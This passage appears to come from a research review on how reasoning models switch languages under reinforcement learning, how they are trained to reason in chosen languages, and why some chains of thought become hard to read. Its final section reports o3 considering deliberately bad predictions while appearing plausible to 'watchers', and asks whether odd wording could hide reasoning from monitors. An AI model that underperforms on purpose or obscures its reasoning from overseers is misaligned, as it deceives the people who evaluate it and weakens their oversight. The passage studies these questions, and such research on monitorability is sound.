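| OLMo-2-1B | Japanese | 7.2% → 52.6% | 86.2% → 2.3% |
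| Llama-3.2-3B | Ukrainian | 53.8% → 70.9% | 82.9% → 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Thai | 58.3% → 74.6% | 94.2% → 84.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Chinese | 62.0% → 69.4% | 95.5% → 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ukrainian | 34.8% → 39.7% | 98.8% → 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Thai | 36.6% → 68.3% | 87.2% → 8.3% |

OLMo-2, trained overwhelmingly on English, collapsed in all five languages. Llama and Qwen kept using Chinese and Japanese, and their use of Korean declined slightly. Llama collapsed in Ukrainian but not in Thai, and Qwen did the reverse, so the amount of training text in a language can't fully explain the collapses. Size doesn't prevent collapse. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 collapsed in Chinese and Korean, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 kept over 90% of its words in each language.

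A model that keeps reasoning in one language when trained on easier problems can switch languages when trained on harder ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B's reasoning traces were still 94% Korean words after training on Korean GSM8K. When the researchers added harder problems, the share fell to 14.5%, and accuracy on the Korean version of MATH500 rose from 27.1% to 46.7%. Fine-tuning on Korean solutions to the same problems kept the traces in Korean, but accuracy reached only 30.9%.

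The collapsed models seem to have learned mainly to use English ability they already had. Training OLMo-2-1B on Chinese problems raised its accuracy by 34.3 points on Chinese questions but only 4.0 points on English ones. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter version solved 35.8% of problems in English but not in Chinese, and training cut that share to 9.9%.

A model can also improve without collapsing into English. Llama gained 16.3 points in Thai while keeping 84% of its words Thai, nearly as much as the 17.1 points it gained in Ukrainian by switching to English.

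The model also has to sample some English traces before the reward can favour them. When the researchers made Llama's sampling less random by lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8, 81% of the words stayed Ukrainian and accuracy reached 65.6% instead of 70.9%. A language consistency reward with weight 0.5 kept a similar share of the words in Ukrainian, but accuracy reached only 62.5%. That is still 8.7 points higher than before training, about half the gain the model made by switching to English.

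Studies from 2026 report the same trade-off. *LANG* finds that training without an explicit language constraint makes models more accurate but less consistent in their language. In *Distill Where the Student Goes*, models use English documents to answer questions in other languages. Reinforcement learning guided by rewards alone lowered language consistency by up to about 27 points, sometimes to below that of the untrained model. This figure is for the answers, not the reasoning traces.

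The Greek models are an exception. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek before they applied reinforcement learning, and 98.2% of its traces were still in Greek afterwards, although the accuracy reward didn't depend on language. The fine-tuned model may have tried English so rarely that there were no correct English traces to reinforce. This suggests that developers can preserve a reasoning language by fine-tuning the model to use it before reinforcement learning, as well as by rewarding it during training.

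### Whether mixing helps

In *Logic-RL*, Xie and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion from Li and colleagues. Wang and colleagues report that responses without language mixing were more accurate on the study's logic puzzles. Li and colleagues object that the study used a small model and a single kind of puzzle.

Another problem with comparing mixed and unmixed responses is that models mix more on harder questions. Suppose a model answers 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones correctly whether or not it mixes, and that it mixes on 10% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones. With equal numbers of each, 48% of its mixed responses and 72% of its unmixed ones will be correct, so mixing will look harmful even though it has no effect. The Tina-Open-RS1 study avoided this problem by comparing attempts at the same question, but even then, a model may switch languages because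 it is already stuck.

The evidence that mixing languages helps is therefore mostly evidence that using a stronger language helps. Models solved more Ukrainian problems when they reasoned in English than when they reasoned in Ukrainian, so a reward for correct answers will reinforce English reasoning. Nobody has shown convincingly that alternating between two languages beats using the better one throughout. The probe is the best attempt so far, but it gained only one or two problems per test.

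Imitation explains much about how models switch languages. Chinese technical writing borrows English terms, and the phrase "Final Answer" probably comes from fine-tuning data. A model can also learn to switch languages without any reinforcement learning of its own. Two models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1 switched languages in 23.6% and 21.2% of Chinese problems, close to R1's 27.1%, even though DeepSeek had removed mixed-language traces from the training examples. But imitation alone doesn't explain why Ukrainian disappeared from Llama's traces within 150 steps of training on problems written in Ukrainian.

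The most plausible account combines these causes. Pretraining and fine-tuning determine which switches a model will produce, and RLVR reinforces those that lead to a language the model performs better in. Many of the other switches are probably a by-product, because a reward based only on the answer doesn't discourage switches that leave the answer unchanged. Three quarters of the switches that Li and colleagues tested on the Gaokao questions were of this kind.

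## Training models to reason in a chosen language

Experiments that force a model to reason in a particular language can't show whether it performs worse because of the language itself or because it has had little practice reasoning in it, but training can supply that practice. Qi and colleagues trained on at most 250 translated examples per language, which was too few to tell the two causes apart. Other studies have used between a thousand and half a million examples, and most of the performance loss disappeared, except on competition mathematics and in languages such as Swahili and Telugu.

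### A thousand examples per language

Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, trained models to reason in nine languages. Three have a lot of training text (Chinese, French and Japanese), three have less (Afrikaans, Thai and Latvian) and three have little (Marathi, Telugu and Swahili). They started from Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had pretrained but not yet taught to follow instructions.

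The researchers took 1,000 English reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1 and made two versions of the set in each of nine languages. Gemini 2.0 Flash translated the traces for one version. For the other, the researchers forced R1 to solve the same problems again in the target language. They trained a separate model on each of the 18 resulting datasets. At test time, they forced every model to reason in the language of the question, and counted a response as correct only if its answer was right and at least 90% of its text was in that language.

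These are the averages over the nine languages (eight for MMLU-ProX, which lacks Latvian):

| Training data | MATH-500 | AIME | MMLU-ProX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 English traces | 33.4% | 8.0% | 24.3% |
| 20,000 English traces | 62.6% | 16.2% | 43.8% |
| 1,000 translated traces | 78.3% | 20.8% | 45.5% |

Some of the improvement came from the language check. On AIME, about 22% of the traces from the models trained on 1,000 English examples failed the check, and each failure counted as a wrong answer. But if those traces had been right as often as the others, the AIME score would still have been only about 10%. Most of the gain therefore came from better reasoning in the target language. When Barua and colleagues repeated the experiment with another base model, Olmo 3 7B, the gains were smaller: 16.5 points on MATH-500, 5.2 on AIME and 1.2 on MMLU-ProX.

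Models trained on translated traces generally scored higher than models trained on traces R1 wrote in the target language. Averaged over the three tests, the gap was 24 points in Chinese, 9 in French and 1 to 4 in most other languages. The Chinese result is surprising, because R1's training included a lot of Chinese.

More training on mathematics can make native reasoning worse. Barua and colleagues gave the same English fine-tuning to Qwen2.5-7B and to a version of it that Alibaba had trained on another trillion tokens, mostly mathematics in English and Chinese. When forced to reason in the nine languages, the original averaged 32.3% on MATH-500, while the mathematical version averaged 12.6%. Accuracy fell even in Chinese, from 76.2% to 39.8%.

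How much accuracy a model loses by reasoning in a language other than English also depends on the length of its traces. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model lost an average of 28.8 points on AIME when it had to reason in the language of the question. On the exam questions in MMLU-ProX, which need much shorter traces, it did slightly better in Chinese and French than in English. The token limit accounts for part of the AIME loss. The model's traces averaged 31,100 tokens in Telugu, compared with 12,100 in English. The limit was 32,768, so many of the Telugu traces must have reached it.

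Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 40.1% on AIME after training on 20,000 English traces and reasoning in English. Models trained on 1,000 translated traces averaged about 19 points lower on the same questions. Because the English model had twenty times as many training examples, this comparison can't show how the others would perform with equal amounts of training data.

### Native and English-pivoted models with equal training

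Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, made a fairer comparison. They had Gemma 3 27B translate about 486,000 English examples, mostly mathematics and code, into French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili. The translator tended to get stuck in loops on long examples and sometimes left out the reasoning trace, so they split the examples into pieces of about 2,000 tokens.

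For each language, the researchers trained two specialists from Qwen3-8B-Base. In French, for example, the native specialist learned from questions, traces and answers in French, while the English-pivoted specialist learned from the same questions and answers with the original English traces. Every specialist trained on 10 to 11 billion tokens with the same settings.

The researchers tested them on the corrected version of MGSM, Global-MMLU, GPQA, AIME and a set of programming problems. Averaged over the five tests, the native specialist scored lower than the English-pivoted one by 1.9 points in Spanish, 2.7 in French, 3.1 in German and Chinese, and 3.5 in Swahili. Most of this difference came from AIME, where the gap was 5 to 7.5 points in the four high-resource languages and 12 points in Swahili. The AIME gap in French was 7 points, compared with about 17 in the study by Barua and colleagues.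 Native reasoning could be better on easier problems. On MGSM, the native Swahili specialist scored 93.2% and the English-pivoted one 89.7%.

Lasbordes and colleagues trained each specialist only once, and all of these average gaps are smaller than the 7.7-point spread between random seeds in the Greek study. The difference is probably real, though, because native reasoning scored lower in all five languages, and again in French when they repeated the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model. Two features of the data would exaggerate it. Translation errors affected only the native specialists' traces, and the native Swahili specialist saw fewer distinct examples (401,000 against 468,000) because many Swahili traces exceeded the 32,768-token limit.

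For Swahili, the language of the training questions affected scores far more than the language of the traces. A specialist trained entirely in English averaged 38.0% on the Swahili tests. Training on Swahili questions raised the average to 70.5% with English traces and 67.0% with Swahili traces.

The researchers also gave the native specialists the English version of each test. The models still reasoned in their own languages, and their average scores rose by 1.3 to 1.4 points for the three European languages, 3.7 for Chinese and 5.5 for Swahili. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that misunderstanding the question causes much of the gap between languages.

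### Transplanting the middle layers

To see where the specialists differed, Lasbordes and colleagues measured how training had changed each layer. For layer L and a given language, the change is

Δ(L, language) = weights after training − weights before training

They then averaged the cosine similarity between the changes for every pair of languages. The average was low in the earliest and latest of the 36 layers and reached about 0.6 in layers 13 to 22. Training in different languages, such as French and Chinese, had therefore changed the middle layers more similarly than the earliest and latest ones.

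This suggested a way to combine the models. The researchers replaced layers 13 to 22 of a native specialist with the same layers from the English specialist, with no further training. The layers were compatible because both models started from the same base model.

For French, the researchers tried seven blocks of ten layers. Nearly all the traces stayed in French when the block ended by layer 22, but the model no longer reliably reasoned in French when the block extended further. Blocks near the start of the network kept the traces in French but barely raised accuracy. For Chinese, about 60% of traces switched to English partway through when the block covered layers 13 to 22, so the researchers used layers 13 to 20 instead.

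| Language | Average: native | Average: swapped | Average: English-pivoted | AIME: native | AIME: swapped | AIME: English-pivoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.4 | 74.8 | 74.3 | 56.1 | 58.5 | 61.3 |
| French | 72.4 | 74.7 | 75.0 | 55.7 | 59.1 | 62.8 |
| German | 72.6 | 75.2 | 75.7 | 54.6 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| Chinese | 70.8 | 71.6 | 73.9 | 53.9 | 55.2 | 59.1 |
| Swahili | 67.0 | 69.1 | 70.5 | 47.7 | 50.3 | 59.7 |

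On the five-test average, the swap closed the whole gap in Spanish, 89% of it in French, 83% in German, 60% in Swahili and 27% in Chinese. But these averages overstate the method's success. On AIME, where the gap was largest, the swap closed only about half of it in the three European languages and about a quarter in Chinese and Swahili. Much of the rest of the gain came from school mathematics and programming, where the swapped models often beat the English-pivoted ones.

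The swap could also have brought in American assumptions. On Global-PIQA, a test of everyday knowledge that native speakers wrote in each language, no swapped model scored more than 0.7 points below the native specialist, and the swapped Swahili model scored 2.3 points higher.

Lasbordes and colleagues conclude that the middle layers hold a reasoning core that is largely independent of language, while the outer layers handle particular languages. This fits the patching and feature experiments, in which models represented concepts in a largely shared space and determined the output language separately. The similar weight changes are weaker evidence than the swap, because all six specialists trained on versions of the same problems and would probably have changed in some similar ways even without a shared core. The swap also doesn't show that reasoning happens only in those ten layers.

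The French specialist improved when given middle layers from the English specialist, but not from the German or Chinese one. The researchers think this is because pretraining had already aligned the middle layers with English, so English reasoning data could build on them more effectively. But the English specialist was the only one trained on untranslated traces, which could also explain the difference. Training an English specialist on traces translated into German and back would help separate these explanations.

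The method itself needs no training, but the specialists require a lot of compute. Translating a billion tokens took about 750 hours on an H100 GPU, so at that rate the 33 billion tokens of translated data would have taken about 24,500 GPU-hours.

### What fine-tuning built in Greek, and what reinforcement learning fixed

Kirouane and Petrocheilos had commercial models solve translated questions in Greek, and kept a reasoning trace only if it reached the right answer. They avoided translating existing traces because the translations came back as summaries, without the false starts and corrections. The final set had about 118,000 examples. Half of them had traces, some of which came unchanged from existing datasets. They fine-tuned four mixture-of-experts models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA on a single server with eight GPUs. The models have 21 to 36 billion parameters but use only about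 4 billion for each token.

After fine-tuning, all four models reasoned in Greek on 97–98% of Greek questions. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos varied only the language of the reasoning trace, accuracy differed by 1.4 points, well within chance. The 17.5-point gap they had found earlier came from comparing different mixes of questions.

Fine-tuning also created defects. The fine-tuned Qwen model left out the answer line the prompt asked for in 24% of its responses to Greek questions, a failure the researchers call fallback. In 3.5% of responses, the final answer leaked into the trace. The fine-tuned model scored 73.7% on the full Greek test, compared with 80.6% for the original, and fallback accounts for part of the difference. Among responses that included the answer line, the two models' mathematics accuracy was nearly the same, at 95.8% and 96.0%, although those may have been the easier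 questions.

Reinforcement learning with automatic checks fixed both defects. The researchers used 2,000 prompts, most of them in matching Greek and English pairs, and had the model attempt each one eight times. They rewarded correct answers, the requested answer line and finishing within the token limit. As a control, they trained another copy with random rewards:

| Qwen model | Missing answer line | Answer leaked into the trace | Traces in Greek |
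|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 24.1% | 3.5% | 98.0% |
| After random rewards | 22.1% | 3.6% | 98.1% |
| After rewards for correctness, format and finishing | 2.5% | 0.0% | 98.2% |

Random rewards had almost no effect, so the improvement came from the content of the reward, not the extra training steps. Each run took about 78 GPU-hours. Accuracy rose to 77.2%, but the increase is within the variation between seeds.

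The training was less effective at letting users choose the reasoning language. The Qwen model that never followed instructions to reason in English had been trained to reason only in Greek, so the researchers added the English original of each Greek problem to the training data. The retrained Qwen model followed the instruction on 44.8% of Greek questions and OpenAI's model on 62.5%, but neither NVIDIA model ever did. Adding a reward for following the instruction raised Qwen's rate to 53.9%. The researchers cannot explain the differences between models.

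### Multiplying the reward in Cantonese

Cantonese is harder to check for automatically, because a trace can consist entirely of Chinese characters and still be in Mandarin. It can also use the simplified characters of mainland China instead of the traditional ones Hong Kong readers expect. About 85 million people speak Cantonese, but models have little Cantonese text to learn from because formal writing in Hong Kong mostly follows Mandarin.

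Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, adapted two Qwen3 models, one with 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. They continued pretraining on 784 million tokens about Hong Kong or in Cantonese, including some English to preserve general ability. Then they added the difference between Qwen's instruction-trained and base weights, which supplied the ability to follow instructions without further training. The merged models still reasoned mostly in Mandarin-style Chinese. Fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning followed. These are the scores on a Hong Kong benchmark of multiple-choice questions:

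| Stage | 8B score | 30B score | Average trace, 30B | Cost, 8B and 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and merging | 69.5 | 74.4 | 1,442 tokens | 103 and 199 TPU-hours |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 49.0 | 61.9 | 158 tokens | 47 and 107 GPU-hours |
| Preference training | 59.2 | 64.2 | 322 tokens | 14 and 115 GPU-hours |
| Reinforcement learning | 62.8 | 73.2 | 155 tokens | 441 and 1,256 GPU-hours |

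Fine-tuning did so much damage because the Cantonese traces were few and short. A quarter of the 8B model's training examples had no trace, in order to preserve its ability to answer directly, and after training it skipped reasoning in 64.5% of its responses. The 30B model often found the right answer early but kept reconsidering it, and a quarter of its benchmark responses hit the token limit.

The reinforcement learning stage used this reward:

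R = m × g × (0.5 × task + 0.5 × form)

The task score measures whether the answer is right, and the form score combines signs of step-by-step reasoning with the lengths of the trace and the response. The gate g is 1 if the response opens with exactly one non-empty trace and 0 otherwise. The multiplier m is the product of a language factor and a script factor. For a Cantonese prompt, the language factor is 1 for Cantonese, 0.55 for Chinese that could be either language, 0.1 for Mandarin and 0 for text mostly in Latin letters. The script factor stays at 1 until simplified characters exceed 5% of the text, then falls to 0 at 20%.

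Suppose every response has a form score of 0.6, passes the gate and uses traditional characters:

right answer, Cantonese: 1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.80

wrong answer, Cantonese: 1 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.30

right answer, Mandarin: 0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.08

A wrong answer in Cantonese gets a higher reward than a right one in Mandarin, so the model can't increase its reward by switching to Mandarin for accuracy. When a language reward is instead added to the accuracy reward, as DeepSeek did for R1, switching can pay off if the language reward's weight is small enough.

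After this stage, both models reasoned in Cantonese. The 30B model finished 1.2 points below the merged version, and the 8B model 6.7 points below. Multiplying by the language score may have helped, but Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model with the score added instead. Some of the recovery may also have come from formatting. The scorer read the answer letter from the start of the response, and the share of answers that were just the letter had fallen from 99% in the merged version to 10% after preference training.

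The evidence about the reasoning itself is limited too. The researchers examined the traces in detail on only eight prompts, and traces averaging 155 tokens provide little evidence about long mathematical reasoning. In programming, the 8B model never fully adopted Cantonese. Its average language multiplier levelled off at 0.76, compared with nearly 1 on other tasks.

### Mixing data for many languages at once

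Because running five training stages for every language would be impractical, Mofakhami and colleagues trained one 3.35-billion-parameter model on a mixture of data. The data included about 2.2 million English examples with reasoning traces, translated traces in 44 other languages (usually no more than 5,000 per language), and 4.9 million ordinary instructions in 67 languages without traces.

They also trained another model on the same data, but with all the reasoning traces in English. In languages other than English, the native-reasoning model scored at most about 3 points lower than the English-reasoning model on five of six tests. On the harder levels of PolyMath, it scored 11.1%, about two fifths lower than the English-reasoning model's 18.6%. Neither model was trained with reinforcement learning, which might have helped with hard mathematics.

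In smaller experiments, Mofakhami and colleagues trained models to reason in English plus one, two or ten other languages. Adding languages didn't lower accuracy, and it made the models more likely to reason in the language of the question, even in languages they had seen no traces in. The ordinary instructions helped with those languages too. English traces were still necessary, especially for difficult mathematics.

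Training a model on a narrow set of tasks can leave it weak at others. Other researchers used reinforcement learning to train M-Thinker-7B on mathematics in five languages. It scored 32.6% on PolyMath, but on open-ended writing in languages other than English it scored 30 out of 100, compared with 85.8 for the smaller model from Mofakhami and colleagues.

### Does good reasoning look the same in every language?

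Most of these methods transfer English reasoning to another language by translating traces or transplanting layers. Some developers instead reward models for producing traces that resemble English ones. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2026) object in *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* that the features of a good English trace may not predict success in other languages.

They collected traces in ten languages from four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on the corrected MGSM and on AIME. They then measured 16 features, including similarity to the English trace, the number of steps, whether each step follows from earlier ones, and how much of the trace consists of planning or self-checking. For each feature and language, they fitted a model that predicts whether the answer is right, and summarised the effect as

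effect = predicted accuracy at one standard deviation above the mean − predicted accuracy at one below

If traces with a lot of self-checking had a predicted accuracy of 70% and those with little had 62%, the effect would be 8 percentage points.

Most features, including similarity to English traces, had a positive effect. But the size of the effect varied considerably between languages, and in some it was negative. The number of steps made almost no difference in any language.

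These are correlations, and question difficulty could explain some of them. On an easy question, a model may take the same direct route in both languages and also get the answer right, so similarity would predict success without causing it. Ki and colleagues partly avoided this problem by generating 32 traces for each question and picking one based on a feature. Choosing the trace most similar in meaning to the English one worked fairly well, but for some models, choosing traces whose steps contributed most to the answer worked better.

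The objection is stronger against rewards for resembling English reasoning than against training on translated traces. A similarity reward penalises a correct solution that uses a different approach, while the studies by Barua and Lasbordes show that models can learn a lot from translated English reasoning. They might learn more from traces that people originally wrote in the target language, but nobody has collected enough of those to find out.

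### What each route costs, and which languages remain behind

| Study | Model size | Data or computing | Traces in the target language | Accuracy compared with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barua and colleagues | 8B | 1,000 translated traces per language | 93–100% | 19 points below English reasoning on AIME |
| Lasbordes and colleagues, with swap | 8B | 10–11 billion training tokens per specialist, plus translation | About 100% | Up to 2.3 points below English-pivoted reasoning |
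| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 21–36B | 118,000 examples, then 78 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for Qwen | 97–98% | Qwen 3.4 points below the original, within seed variation |
| Cheng and colleagues | 8B and 30B | About 500 and 1,480 GPU-hours, plus TPU time | Checked on eight prompts | 6.7 and 1.2 points below the merged models |
| Mofakhami and colleagues | 3.35B | Up to about 5,000 translated traces for most languages, plus millions of other examples | 94–98% | Within about 3 points of the English-reasoning twin, but 7.5 below on PolyMath |

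The accuracy figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They suggest that getting a model to reason in the chosen language takes less training data than recovering its accuracy. A thousand examples were enough for nearly complete language matching, while half a million still left AIME accuracy several points short of full recovery. The Greek results suggest that a short round of reinforcement learning is worthwhile for a developer whose model already reasons in the right language, at least for fixing the format of answers. Mixing data is the most practical way to train for many languages at once, provided that users don't need competition mathematics.

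Swahili, Telugu and Marathi remain furthest behind. The models that Barua and colleagues trained on translated traces scored 59.5% on exam questions in French, but 40.0% in Marathi, 34.0% in Telugu and 26.5% in Swahili. Even after the layer swap, Swahili reasoning was 9 points behind English-pivoted reasoning on AIME. Cantonese also lags on hard problems. Partway through its reinforcement learning, the 30B model solved 63% of a set of mathematics problems in English and 38% of them in Cantonese.

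More native traces alone may not close these gaps. When Lasbordes and colleagues gave their native Swahili specialist the Global-MMLU questions in English, its score rose from 62.0% to 79.0%, although it still reasoned in Swahili. Its main weakness on those questions was understanding Swahili, which probably depends more on how much Swahili text the model saw in pretraining than on how many native traces it was trained on.

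## Hard-to-read reasoning in released models

A language detector can label every line of a reasoning trace as English even when nobody can follow it. The model may drop words, give common words meanings of its own, or repeat words that don't seem to mean anything. The best-known examples come from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported many of them in a study of scheming, which is when a model covertly works against its developers' intentions.

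### Odd words in o3

*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) collects examples that range from slightly odd to incomprehensible. In one, o3 considers giving deliberately bad predictions while trying "to appear plausible to watchers", which is easy to follow because the watchers are presumably people who might check its work. In another, a remark about tests turns into "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade", and o3 then repeats words such as "disclaim" more than ten times. Such loops can end abruptly. After one, o3 wrote "Ok I'm going insane" and returned to the question in mostly ordinary English.

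These words are far more common in o3's traces than in normal writing. On science questions, "marinade" appears 8,344 times as often. If it made up one in a million words of normal text, it would make up about one in 120 words of o3's reasoning on those questions.

Changes in how a model uses ordinary words are harder to notice. OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) followed o3 through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Early on, the model rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later it used these words more often, and a larger share of the uses referred to something outside the scenario it was working on, such as whatever was monitoring or grading it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, "scoreboard" could mean part of the game or the system that computes the model's reward.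 The model also wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI" across five alignment tests. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, but the model seems to use the name for almost anything to do with safety or evaluation.

Comparing a model's word counts with those of web text quickly finds "marinade". It is much less useful for finding common words used with new meanings, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read many traces to spot these. Changes of meaning are therefore the more serious problem for anyone overseeing a model. A reader can see that "illusions illusions marinade" is unintelligible, but can misread a sentence about a scoreboard without noticing.

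The loops and the changes of meaning also seem to come from different stages of training. Traces from before o3's safety training contain far fewer loops of "disclaim" and "illusions" than the released model's traces, so the safety training, which included fine-tuning on example traces, probably produced most of the loops. The earlier traces were already hard to read in other ways. The model often left out small words and wrote sentences such as "They can inspect vantage of conversation" and "Myself want to pass".

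### Jose's comparison of 14 models

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, compared 14 models to test whether illegible reasoning extends beyond OpenAI's models. R1 made three attempts at each of 100 hard science questions from GPQA. Jose removed the answer options to make the questions harder. GPT-4o then scored each reasoning trace for illegibility, with higher scores for traces that were harder to follow.

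The least legible models were R1-Zero, with an average of 4.59, R1, with 4.30, and QwQ, with 3.78. Smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs averaged about 3.3. The worst traces mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters, yet the final answers were coherent. Claude models were the exception, with notably more legible traces. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to be less legible. Traces also became less legible as questions got harder.

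The link with question difficulty may partly come from how GPT-4o graded the traces. Jose has since heard from others that GPT-4o gave some traces high scores because the reasoning was hard to follow, even though the wording was clear. Hard chemistry questions would produce more such traces.

Jose truncated the reasoning at a legibility threshold and had the model answer from the part before the cut, which reduced accuracy by 53%. Truncation removes everything after the cut, including any clear sentences that follow the strange ones, and the extra computation the model does each time it writes another token. Cutting a readable trace short can lower accuracy in a similar way, as it did for Liu and colleagues' models on competition problems.

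The result therefore shows that the model needed something in the rest of the trace, but not that the odd words carried information. A researcher could test whether they did by cutting readable traces at the same point for comparison, or by replacing only the odd passages with plain sentences or filler of the same length.

In a separate test, Jose generated 100 traces for each of 100 questions and checked whether more legible traces were more often correct. Overall, legibility correlated very little with accuracy. On many individual questions, accuracy rose or fell as legibility increased, but some of those differences would arise by chance.

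### A second test of R1

Anyone can download R1, so many companies run it on their own servers, and some set it up badly. Jose had used OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to such companies, and all of the R1 requests in the main test went to one called Targon. nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, ran the same code on the same questions with another company, Novita:

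| R1 on GPQA questions without answer options | Targon (Jose) | Novita (nostalgebraist) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from Novita scored above 5. One of the three that scored 5 lost marks partly for its complex chemical notation. In Jose's data, 42 of the 60 traces that scored 7 or more led to wrong answers. On the questions where Targon's traces averaged at least 7, R1 was wrong 78% of the time on Targon's servers and 48% on Novita's.

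Both companies apparently ran R1 with its weights compressed to 8 bits, so compression can't explain the difference. The most likely cause is a fault in how Targon ran the model. Jose found this convincing and conceded that the paper doesn't support some of its claims with good evidence.

The correction removes the best evidence that R1 often writes gibberish, but it doesn't settle whether other models do. Jose thinks, without much confidence, that the QwQ results depend less on which company runs the model. DeepSeek's own report that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read doesn't depend on these companies' servers.

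Jose also argues that illegible reasoning could still be useful, even if clear reasoning would be more useful. For example, a model might solve 30% of problems if it stops when its trace becomes illegible, 40% if it continues illegibly, and 50% if it continues in clear prose. nostalgebraist's results bear on whether clear prose helps more than illegible text, while the truncation test bears on whether illegible text helps more than stopping. nostalgebraist suspects that Targon's gibberish was no better than stopping, but hasn't tested this.

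### What could produce the odd wording

The wording may drift because a reward for correct answers does nothing to keep it stable, as Sullivan and Koller proved. 1a3orn compares this to people on an isolated island, whose language would change over four centuries without becoming better suited to the island. If drift were the whole explanation, developers could require ordinary English without losing accuracy. 1a3orn thinks they would lose some, but the usual evidence for this, DeepSeek's test of its language consistency reward, is weak.

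The odd text might instead help the model reason. It could encode information more densely than English, or it could help the model abandon a line of thought that isn't working. 1a3orn suggests that a model might fill its trace with nonsense until its earlier ideas are far enough back to have less influence. If the odd text helps, deleting it should lower accuracy. Outsiders can't run that test on o3, because OpenAI publishes neither its weights nor its full traces.

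The public traces of DeepSeek-V3.2 give little support to the idea that hard-to-read reasoning packs more meaning into each token. DeepSeek penalised long traces when it trained the model, and on long logic puzzles the model drops verbs, leaves out spaces and shortens names. But the abbreviations "Dg" and "Fs" take two tokens each, while "Dog" and "Fish" take one. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, but only 89 with the full words restored.

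This looks more like an imitation of how people write notes. Reasoning models sometimes reproduce people's typing errors. One wrote 也不知到 instead of 也不知道 ("also don't know"). People make this mistake because they type Chinese by its sound, and 到 and 道 are both pronounced *dào*. A model doesn't type, so it must have learned the error from human text.

Some of the text may be vestigial reasoning, meaning text that once accompanied right answers and that nothing has since removed. If a model happens to repeat a word after a good piece of reasoning, training can strengthen the repetition along with the reasoning. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins several important games in red socks and keeps wearing them.

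A model can keep writing sensible reasoning that it no longer needs to reach its answer. In one experiment, a model learned to approve or reject loan applications by a hidden rule, such as one based on the applicant's nationality. When the experimenters made it answer without writing a trace, it gave mostly the same answers, with slightly lower accuracy. It had apparently learned during training to apply the rule directly, and the written reasoning remained because training didn't penalize it. However, applying one rule to a loan application is easy, so the result is weak evidence about long problems.

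According to Meta's report on its coding model CWM, gibberish usually earned lower rewards and declined early in reinforcement learning, but it could increase later, when some attempts that contained it succeeded.

Leftover text can also become useful indirectly. In comments on 1a3orn's essay, Jose and Schoen both suggest that the meaning of the odd words contributes nothing, but that the model may have come to rely on having them there, perhaps because each one gives it another pass through the network. Deleting them would then lower accuracy a little even if they meant nothing, so a small drop wouldn't show whether the words were leftovers or a code. A length penalty would probably remove many leftovers, but it would also push the model to fit more meaning into fewer words.

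Finally, the text may have a consistent meaning that outsiders lack the context to understand, like someone else's hurried notes. "Watchers" and "Redwood" fit this explanation well. *人类，越来越难理解AI* ("Humans find AI harder and harder to understand"; Techno 之王, 2026) recounts a podcast interview with Schoen, who has read many of these traces. He said that o3-style words such as "craft" and "illusions" are close to their English meaning about a third of the time. "Craft", for example, often refers to putting together the message the user will see. The rest of the time, the meaning was too vague for him to determine.

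The model doesn't seem able to decode the rest either. When a user asked o3 to explain a string of its own odd words, it tried initials, synonyms and letter counts, then began repeating the same words in a loop. Another user put some of the words in a prompt, and o3 ignored them and did the task. When the user substituted random words, o3 commented on the word salad, and the words influenced its output. Both tests were informal and put the words in the user's message, so the model might handle them differently in its own reasoning trace.

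There is little sign that o3 uses strange words to hide its reasoning. If it did, those words should be most common when it has something to hide, but "marinade" appears at 6,943 times its normal frequency in alignment tests, which is less often than on science questions. 1a3orn also sees no obvious way for a model to learn to hide its reasoning if its developer doesn't train on the trace's content.

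These examples need more than one explanation. Words used with a changed meaning, such as "watchers", look like shorthand that developed during training, and a reader with enough context can recover some of the meaning. The loops of "disclaim" and "illusions" look more like leftovers or a malfunction, since repeating a phrase a dozen times is a very inefficient way to record a thought.

### Why other models stay readable

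Most other reasoning models write much plainer English than o3. In 2026, users of the forum LessWrong debated at length whether this is because developers trained those models to write plainly or because reinforcement learning usually doesn't make readable wording harder to read.

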